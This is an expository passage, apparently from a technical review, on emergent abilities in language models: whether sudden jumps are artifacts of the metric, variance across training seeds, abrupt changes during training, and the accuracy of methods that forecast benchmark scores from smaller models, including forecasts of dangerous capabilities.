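In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) give a reason to think that performance may be changing even where a curve is flat. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models answered them. Their continuous score uses the squared error in the probability of the correct option.

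As training compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose for good. Among the smaller models the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average score hardly moved. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave an average of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one.

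Growing confidence might explain part of this. As a model becomes more confident, its score rises on questions where it favours the right answer and falls on those where it favours a wrong one. Scores on the easy and hard groups would then diverge even if the models' abilities did not change, though this would not explain why scores on the easy questions later fell.

Wu and Lo found that the overall curves for MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic still rose sharply under this continuous score, while the curve for a third dataset, Persian-QA, became smooth.

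### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most charts of performance against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers (the usual architecture for language models) at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster.

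Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters, so the researchers also recorded the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. This measure is continuous, but it still reflects whether the whole answer is right. If the largest loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token gets the full answer right.

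Suppose that runs in the low cluster score 5% and runs in the high cluster score 90%, and that larger models are more likely to land in the high cluster. The probabilities in the table are invented. The last column shows one possible outcome for a developer who trains a single model at each size.

| Relative size | Chance of high cluster | Average of many runs | Most common score | One run per size |
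|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% |
| 8 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 5% |
| 16 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| 32 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Across the same runs, the average score climbs steadily while the most common score jumps once. With one run per size, about 55% of series show a single clean jump. In almost all the others, at least one larger model scores below a smaller one. Averaging three runs per size wouldn't help much, because the average could only be 5%, 33%, 62% or 90%.

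Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition results. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. But the cluster of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly, once models had three layers or, in models of fixed depth, two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer. This skill does seem to require a minimum model size, well below the size at which most runs succeed.

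An average can also hide a change in what the models are doing. In a test of English grammar, three-layer models applied the rule inconsistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but a few settled on a different rule and scored 0%. Either group could have an average of 70%.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the models scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25% or more. The models' losses on MMLU also formed clusters, but their ordinary training losses did not. This is weaker evidence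 than the addition results, because repairing a damaged model differs from training a new one and the clusters mostly reflect whether a model relearned the answer format.

It is unclear how common such clusters are in ordinary pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A flip between 5% and 90% on one test in ten would have moved the average by 8.5 points, so these runs did not differ in that way. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models. Large differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting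 weights varied.

### Jumps within a single run

Researchers knew of sudden gains during training before the dispute over metrics began. In 2022 they described "grokking" in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network fitted its training examples early, stayed near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improved sharply. Researchers later examined the networks' internals and found that the general solution had been forming gradually during the plateau. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that these experiments differ from language-model training in many ways, including dataset size and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over.

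Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, an open family of models with many saved checkpoints, or intermediate versions. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied with the seed. It came earlier on average in larger models, and in some of the small ones it never came.

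This score is continuous, so exact matching can't have caused the jump. The researchers also copied attention patterns (records of which earlier tokens each head draws on) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the gain, so something inside the network had evidently changed. However, the checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so the rise may have been smooth on a finer scale, and the main results use only one prompt per task.

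Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found abrupt swings in the scores of a larger model, OLMo3-32B. Their prompts contain solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer is, say, 8. A model that just continues the pattern answers 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and scores on ten common datasets looked stable.

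The swings remained when the researchers used the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers. A change of scale wouldn't remove them either. The test does exaggerate their size, because copying the pattern gives the wrong answer to every question at once. On an ordinary benchmark, where few questions depend on whether the model copies the pattern, the same change might hardly show in the average score.

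A developer's choice of checkpoint can still matter. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the first scored 36.3% and the second 29.8%.

### Smooth averages of sudden gains

Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation treats a smoothly falling average loss as the loss on the tokens of an answer. Du and colleagues point out that the two differ, because pre-training loss is averaged over every token in the training documents. This average can fall smoothly even if the loss on one kind of question doesn't.

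Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose that predicting text takes a long list of skills, each either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently needed ones first. Each token needs one skill, and the share of tokens that need the k-th skill is

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0

If a token costs one unit of loss until the model learns its skill and nothing afterwards, the loss after n skills is the total share of the skills still missing:

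L(n) = pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ≈ constant × n^−α

This is a power law, the same smooth shape researchers observe in real losses. With α = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, the loss is 5.8% of its starting value after 10 skills and 0.6% after 100. Learning the 101st skill then lowers the remaining loss by only 1%, even though every token that needs it goes from unsolved to solved.

Experiments on artificial tasks show the same effect. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small logic tasks that appeared with different frequencies. The loss on each task collapsed suddenly, at different times, but the transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as in the median task. An average over only a handful of tasks would still show steps, because the smoothing requires many tasks and widely spread learning times,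 as *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) notes.

Real language models fit this picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues found that, across the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any gradual curve could consist of steps too small to see.

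Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for those steps. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each token of the answers. Grouping tokens with similar loss curves separated the digit positions but didn't pick out the cases where the model had to carry a 1. They then split each token's loss change into contributions from different directions of movement in the model's weights. Carrying cases made up 97% of the purest group they got this way, compared with 51% of the purest group from ordinary loss curves.

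Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted "hidden breakthroughs", which come after the average loss has levelled off. These appeared in 35.5% of the groups from the split-up loss and in none of the groups from ordinary loss. They define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so the percentage shows when the fastest changes came but not how sudden they were. Their plots do show abrupt changes, including some for grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Both of the models they studied are tiny by current standards.

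*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes a similar claim about an even smaller model, which learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Statistics on the words it produced changed abruptly at a point where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But this is again an exact-match measure, since a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the result does little to separate a real transition from an effect of the metric.

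Averages can also make a slowdown hard to interpret. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) argues that loss begins to fall more slowly because examples interfere with each other, so that worsening on some offsets most of the improvement on others. The average can therefore level off while the model is still changing a good deal.

### Training runs, model families and the frontier

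Grokking, the Pythia jumps and the OLMo3 swings all happened within single training runs. They show that a skill can appear, and sometimes disappear, over a small part of training, but not how the finished models in a family will compare.

Du and colleagues' threshold links the two, because their models of different sizes follow the same curve. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

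L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) to 2.2 and solving for N gives the size at which scores start to leave chance:

N = N₀ × (2.2 − L∞)^(−1/α)

Smaller models perform at chance and larger ones do better, which is the pattern Wei and colleagues reported. A small error in the threshold can greatly change the model size required to reach it. If L∞ were 1.7 and α were 0.3, moving the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 would double the required size. Zhao and colleagues' results also indicate that when each size has only one run, the size at which a family appears to jump is partly luck.

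None of these experiments measured the frontier over time, which consists of the best scores so far from models by many developers, with different training data and tokenizers. Their results therefore apply to it only in part. A record cannot fall, so a chart of records would not show swings like those in OLMo3. The best of many runs also tends to reach a high score earlier than a typical run. If one run has a 20% chance of landing in the high cluster, the best of ten independent runs has an 89% chance.

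The frontier could therefore jump on a test of one skill while a typical model of the same size still fails. It could also rise smoothly on an average over many skills, even if models gained each skill suddenly. Because the public usually sees only finished models, a skill that developed gradually over months of training can still appear as a jump on the release date.

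## Predicting all-or-nothing results from smoother scores

If a jump in exact-match scores is an artifact of the metric, researchers should be able to predict it from small models' results on a smoother score. Several groups have tried this since 2023, and their predictions have been accurate on some benchmarks and inaccurate on many others.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict even though the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) breaks the scoring of a question into steps to find where it stops being predictable.

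The first quantity is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself, p(right). The next step compares it with the other options on the list:

share = p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + p(wrong₃)]

Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

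The researchers scored five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability didn't affect rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and using accuracy reduced it further. The Brier score, which is calculated from the normalized probabilities, did no better than they did. Schaeffer's team had used Brier scores in 2023 to remove jumps from progress curves, so a score can evidently change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

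Some of the final drop comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong. Even if a question flips only once as compute grows, from wrong to right, its rank correlation with compute can exceed 0.75 only if between a quarter and three quarters of the models get it right. But this doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which occurs between two continuous scores.

That fall comes from the wrong options. In the invented example below, three models of increasing size answer a four-option question. Every model gives two of the wrong options a probability of 5% each.

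| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right answer | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Log-likelihood | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Probability of most tempting wrong answer | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Right answer's share | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right answer's probability doubles at each step, but accuracy falls before it recovers. This could happen if the medium model gives more probability to answers that sound scientific, whether or not they are true.

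Such reversals needn't cancel out over a whole test. If 30 questions in 100 behave like this one and the rest don't change, accuracy drops by 30 points between the small and medium models while the average log-likelihood rises. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that moving probability from one wrong option to another can change accuracy even if the total on wrong options stays the same. With four options, a model always gets the question right if it puts more than 50% of the probability on the correct option, and always gets it wrong if it puts less than 25% there. Between those values, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options, and a model that is just starting to do better than chance will often be in that range.

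The obvious remedy is to forecast the probability of each wrong option as well. In the researchers' data, these probabilities tended to rise with the right answer's, but they varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the right answer.

### Forecasting pass rates

Programming tests have no wrong options to model, because a program either passes its checks or fails. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of this kind, for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

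−mean[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed.

OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

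People usually quote the average pass rate, which even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate would not determine. Pass rates of 90% and 0.1% on two problems have the same mean logarithm as 3% on both, but they average 45% rather than 3%. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so the formula only covers problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, which excludes the problems on which a jump would be most surprising.

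Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got further down the scale by letting the number of attempts vary. They sampled answers to each problem until r of them had passed, with r as low as 1 or 2, and estimated

pass rate ≈ r / K

where K is the number of attempts, up to a limit of about 100,000. This can pick up pass rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

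The estimate is biased upward when r is small, because a lucky early success can raise it a lot. With r = 1, it averages 4.7 times the true rate when the true rate is 1%, and 9.2 times when it is 0.01%. Since the bias is larger at lower rates, it inflates the smallest models' estimated rates most and could make the curve look flatter than it is. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias but requires at least two successes.

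To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same rate as models grow. Multiplying the token probabilities, as in the exact-match formula, then gives

pass rate = exp(−cN^(−α)), so log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α log N

which is a straight line in log N, the logarithm of the number of parameters. They trained two series of models on different text, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and forecast the largest from the rest. One method fitted a line to the whole test and the other fitted one to each problem.

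| Test | Actual pass rate | Whole-test forecast | Problem-by-problem forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is in the first row, where the problem-by-problem forecast was off by 0.05% of the actual value. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emoji, the same method was off by 19%. All of these extrapolations are short, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one. That model also failed at least 94% of the time, so none of the forecasts reached the steep part of the curve.

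Hu and colleagues also found that on five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns in the prompt, improvement in pass rates accelerated even on this doubly logarithmic scale, instead of following the straight line. The need for several reasoning steps can't explain this, because if each step follows the formula at its own speed, the slowest step eventually holds back the rest and the combined curve slows down. The researchers suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve based on this idea fits the data better, but each task had only 20 questions, and the researchers fitted the curves to results they already had.

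### Forecasting through the loss on the answer

Sampling until success doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone often earns 25%. Most forecasts of these tests go through the loss on the right answer. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first fitted this loss, L, to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

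L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

They then converted the loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Everything except N, D and L is a fitted constant. For accuracy to rise as loss falls, a and k must have opposite signs.

The fit used 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Together they used less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and missed by about 4 points on average. On ARC Challenge they missed by about 17% of the actual score.

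However, the MMLU forecast was for an easier format, in which the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each answer. In the usual format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Bhagia and colleagues note that models don't gain this ability until they have several billion parameters, so their small models could not have shown it.

The loss Bhagia's team used also ignores the wrong options, which, according to Schaeffer's team, are what make accuracy hard to predict. When Bhagia's team tried a loss that includes them, the prediction error on MMLU rose from about 1% of the actual score to nearly 20%, though predictions for some other benchmarks improved. Apparently a measure can be harder to extrapolate even if it contains more of the information that determines accuracy.

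An error in the forecast loss changes predicted accuracy most when the target model falls near the middle of the sigmoid. Suppose accuracy rises from 25% to 100% with k = −10, and the forecast loss is off by 0.05. This error shifts predicted accuracy by about 9 points in the middle of the curve, but by less than 1 point near the top, where L is 0.4 below L₀. Accurate forecasts for models that have nearly mastered a test are therefore weak evidence that the method can forecast a steep rise.

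*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a much longer extrapolation. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), from the loss of models trained with at most 10²². The forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more compute than the small ones, to fit the sigmoid relating loss to accuracy, so it extrapolated the loss over a 3,800-fold increase in compute but not the link between loss and accuracy.

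Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that using two steps compounds the errors of both, and that one formula is enough:

−log Q = A / C^α, with Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues missed by 2.0 points on average over twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 on GSM8K. Bhagia's team had found the opposite, with direct forecasts missing by more than 30 points on average. But Krajewski's team extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of their largest fitted model, while Bhagia's team extrapolated to roughly 200 times for their larger target. Krajewski's team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so their results don't show whether anyone could have predicted when a model would start scoring above chance.

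### How often the forecasts fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. On 18 (39%), performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the pre-training loss. On the rest, it got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was very noisy, or rose suddenly in an S-shape. The share of tasks that could be predicted is probably higher than 39%, because that figure counts only tasks that fit a particular kind of formula. A sigmoid, for example, might describe some of the sudden rises, at least once they are under way.

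Small changes in set-up could also alter the trend. When researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on programming code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options.

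Poor tuning may explain some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose. They couldn't find a usable trend in pre-training loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 they found an accurate one in models as small as 4 million parameters. Trying more combinations should help developers forecast the loss, but not convert it into accuracy.

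Another approach is to forecast accuracy with a neural network instead of a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that uses a model's earlier accuracy scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped fits. Because the network needs a record of earlier accuracy, it may be less useful when that record is all zeros.

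The most direct attack on that problem so far keeps the all-or-nothing marking and makes the questions easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), small models get help, for example the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Accuracy then rises off the floor, and it turns out to vary smoothly with both the amount of help, H, and the logarithm of compute, C. Leaving out a term for the floor, the fitted law is

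accuracy = l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is the standard sigmoid and l and u are its lower and upper limits. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Across the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the researchers based their forecasts on only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which both scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. A standard fit predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%. It scored 12%, and the forecast that used hints was within 3 points of that.

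Some forms of hint work better than others. On one family, showing part of the solution and hiding words from it gave forecasts that were far off in opposite directions, and only their average was good. Mixing in a stronger model's predictions did better there, with an average error of 3.3 points, but the error rose to 10.2 when van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run per model size instead of several. Every method needs benchmarks with verified solutions.

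### Partial credit and its weights

Partial credit changes how the same questions are scored. It is the natural choice for long tasks, which even good models often fail to finish, but someone has to decide what counts as partial progress.

Suppose a sorting program has to pass ten unit tests (small automatic checks), and three of them use lists that are empty, have one item or are already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged passes those three and scores 30% without sorting anything, while one that sorts perfectly but prints the list instead of returning it may score 0%. Edit distance can also mislead. A program with one wrong comparison sign can be one character away from the reference solution and never work, while a correct program written differently can be hundreds of characters away.

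Rubrics award points for each part of an answer, which makes the weights explicit. In the invented example below, five successive models have to set up a problem and then solve it. Each model's success rates on the two parts stay fixed while the weights change.

| Model | Sets it up | Solves it | Score, 90% weight on set-up | Score, 50% | Score, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 18 | 10 | 2 |
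| 2 | 40% | 0% | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 54 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 73 | 45 | 17 |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 98 | 90 | 82 |

When set-up carries 90% of the weight, scores rise almost steadily, and when it carries 10%, they rise sharply at the end. A straight line through the first three scores in the 90% column gives a forecast of 90 for the fifth model, close to the actual 98. But the model would also score 90 if it never solved anything, so the forecast looks accurate because the score mostly measures set-up rather than solving.

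Changing the weights can also change the order of the models, which a monotone transformation can't do. A model that always sets the problem up but never solves it scores 90 under the first rubric and 10 under the last. A model that sets it up 70% of the time and solves it 40% of the time scores 67 under the first and 43 under the last.

Researchers have many smoother scores to choose from. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict each token of expert solutions, using ten metrics and eight ways of weighting the tokens to produce 80 scores. Even the best single score, picked with hindsight, had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with accuracy on six hard benchmarks. The best combination of three scores reached 0.88 with hindsight and 0.78 on held-out benchmarks. The 0.78 is more trustworthy,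 because picking the best of 82,160 possible combinations with hindsight can inflate the result. It is still much higher than the 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text, so partial information can be very useful for ranking models. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted gaps between models are the right size.

Lenient and strict marking can rank models differently even without a rubric. The common measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If model A solves every problem 2% of the time, and model B solves 5% of the problems half the time and the rest never, B has the higher average score, 2.5% against 2%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, A solves about 64% of them and B solves 5%. Van Adrichem's team compared rankings by average score and by pass@k for seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.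 The rankings agreed fairly well at k = 5 and hardly at all at k = 50.

A partial score is easier to defend if its designers fix the weights before seeing the curve, publish the score for each part, and check that models with higher partial scores also finish the whole task more often. The last check is possible only once some models finish the task.

### Forecasting dangerous abilities

OpenAI gave safety as a reason for forecasting capabilities, and van Adrichem's team hopes to help developers anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous ones. For many of these abilities, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A cyberattack that gets through nine of ten defences may do little harm, so a partial-credit score could cause alarm years too early. The score could also keep rising steadily while models remain unable to complete the last step, and then they could suddenly become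 able to complete it.

Even very low pass rates can matter if an attacker can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Measuring such rates directly is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-range test, a simulated network for models to attack, costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At a pass rate of 0.1%, getting one success would take a thousand attempts on average, or $3 million to $5 million for one task. Replaying part of a successful attack as a hint and letting the model continue from there could reduce the cost, but the researchers haven't tested this on agents or on dangerous tasks.

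The tasks on which progress sped up in Hu's experiments are more worrying, because a forecaster who had only the smaller models' results would have fitted a good straight line and underestimated the larger models. Hu and colleagues warn that any curve fitted to the early part of an ability's growth could fail in this way if a different mechanism takes over later. Better measurement of small models wouldn't reveal that mechanism unless it already affected their scores.

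## Accuracy, error rates and log-odds near the floor and the ceiling

A score that runs from 0% to 100% has to flatten as it nears the top, even if models keep improving at the same rate. Vaintrob points out that when most of a test's questions are of medium difficulty, steady progress produces small gains, then large ones, then small ones again.

For example, suppose question difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model correctly answers every question whose difficulty is below its ability. If the models' ability rises from 2 to 8 by one unit a year, their scores are 2%, 9%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 91% and 98%. The last gain is 7 points, down from 25 in the middle, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

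A real slowdown would look much the same. If ability had risen by only half a unit in the final year, the last score would have been 95%, and if it had risen by two units, 99.6%. A fourfold difference in the rate of progress moves the score by less than 5 points, and on a test of 200 questions chance alone often moves it by 1 or 2 points. A flat curve near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that ability has stopped rising. A score that stuck at 60% for two years would be much better evidence, provided the remaining questions had correct answers that a better model could find.

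### Fitting curves to the best scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three curves to the best scores to date on five benchmarks: a straight line, a logistic curve (a symmetrical S) and a Gompertz curve (an S that leaves the floor quickly and approaches the ceiling slowly). Krakauer compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as a curve fits better and rises with every parameter it uses. The table gives each curve's AIC minus that of the best curve, so the best curve has a value of 0.

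| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MATH | 9 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 12.9 |

Differences of about 2 mean little, so the data on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval barely distinguish a curve approaching a ceiling from a line that would pass through it. The line is clearly the best fit on MATH, a set of competition problems, and clearly the worst on GPQA Diamond.

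Even those two results are fragile, because the S-shaped curves have four parameters and no benchmark has more than ten points. The standard correction for small samples adds 60 to the AIC of a four-parameter curve fitted to seven points, but only 8 to that of a straight line (counting the size of the noise as one more parameter in each). Applying it to Krakauer's figures ranks the straight line first on all five benchmarks. The S-curves that ranked first before the correction have ceilings of 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and an impossible 104% for HumanEval. A straight line would soon pass 100%, so it can't hold for long either, but the scores alone give little support to any particular curve or to any estimate of the ceiling.

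### Guessing, failures and odds

Several common transforms try to undo the effects of the floor and the ceiling. The simplest is the correction for guessing that Krajewski and colleagues used in their forecasts. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance c of being right each time, then

K = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 25%, so an accuracy of 40% becomes 20%.

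The correction only subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it can't turn a slowdown into a speed-up. But it does change ratios. A rise from 30% to 35% becomes a doubling from 6.7% to 13.3%, so the correction can greatly change a curve of log(accuracy) or log-odds near the floor. It doesn't change the shape of a log(1/error) curve, because it multiplies every error rate by the same number.

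Blind guessing also describes many models poorly. A model that can rule out two of four options gets half of its guesses right, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as full knowledge. A model that picks a tempting wrong answer, as the smaller models did on Wu and Lo's question about where heat "doesn't flow from", can score below chance. Its corrected score is then negative, so the logarithm is undefined.

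At higher accuracies, the right transform depends on how much a success or a failure matters to the user. The table shows four accuracies in units that different users might care about.

| Accuracy | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Average steps per failure | Nines, log₁₀(1/error) | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 to 1 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
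| 99% | 10 | 100 | 2 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

If every failure costs the same, the error rate is the natural measure. Suppose a misread invoice costs $20 to correct. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% saves $200 per thousand invoices, and so does raising it from 50% to 51%. For a company processing these invoices, a curve that flattens near the top correctly shows that there is little money left to save.

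When an agent has to carry out a long chain of steps, one mistake can ruin the whole chain. If mistakes are independent, the average number of steps per failure is 1/error, and each additional nine of reliability multiplies it by ten. Plotting the number of nines treats every tenfold increase as equal progress. For someone who values each additional step equally, 1/error is the better scale, and its curve bends upward much more sharply.

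Log-odds come from models of contests such as the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The odds are then γᵢ/γⱼ, so the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C equally often, the odds of A beating C are 9 to 1, a 90% chance.

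Treating a benchmark as a contest between a model and the questions works well only if the questions are about equally hard. Suppose that a model's odds of answering correctly improve by a factor of 2.7 on every question, which adds 1 to the log-odds for each question. If the model started with a 50% chance on every question, its accuracy rises from 50% to 73%, and the log-odds of its overall accuracy also rise by 1. If it started with a 95% chance on half of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, its accuracy rises only from 50% to 55%, and the log-odds of its overall accuracy rise by 0.2, a fifth as much for the same improvement.

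### Wrong answer keys and short tests

Log-odds and log(1/error) stretch the top of the scale, so they also magnify the effect of any defect in the test. Suppose that 5% of the answer keys are wrong, so that a model gets no credit on those questions even if its answers are right. A model with a true accuracy of 99% then scores about 94.1%, and a model with a true accuracy of 99.9%, which makes a tenth as many mistakes, scores about 94.9%. Their log-odds should be 4.6 and 6.9, but the measured values are 2.8 and 2.9.

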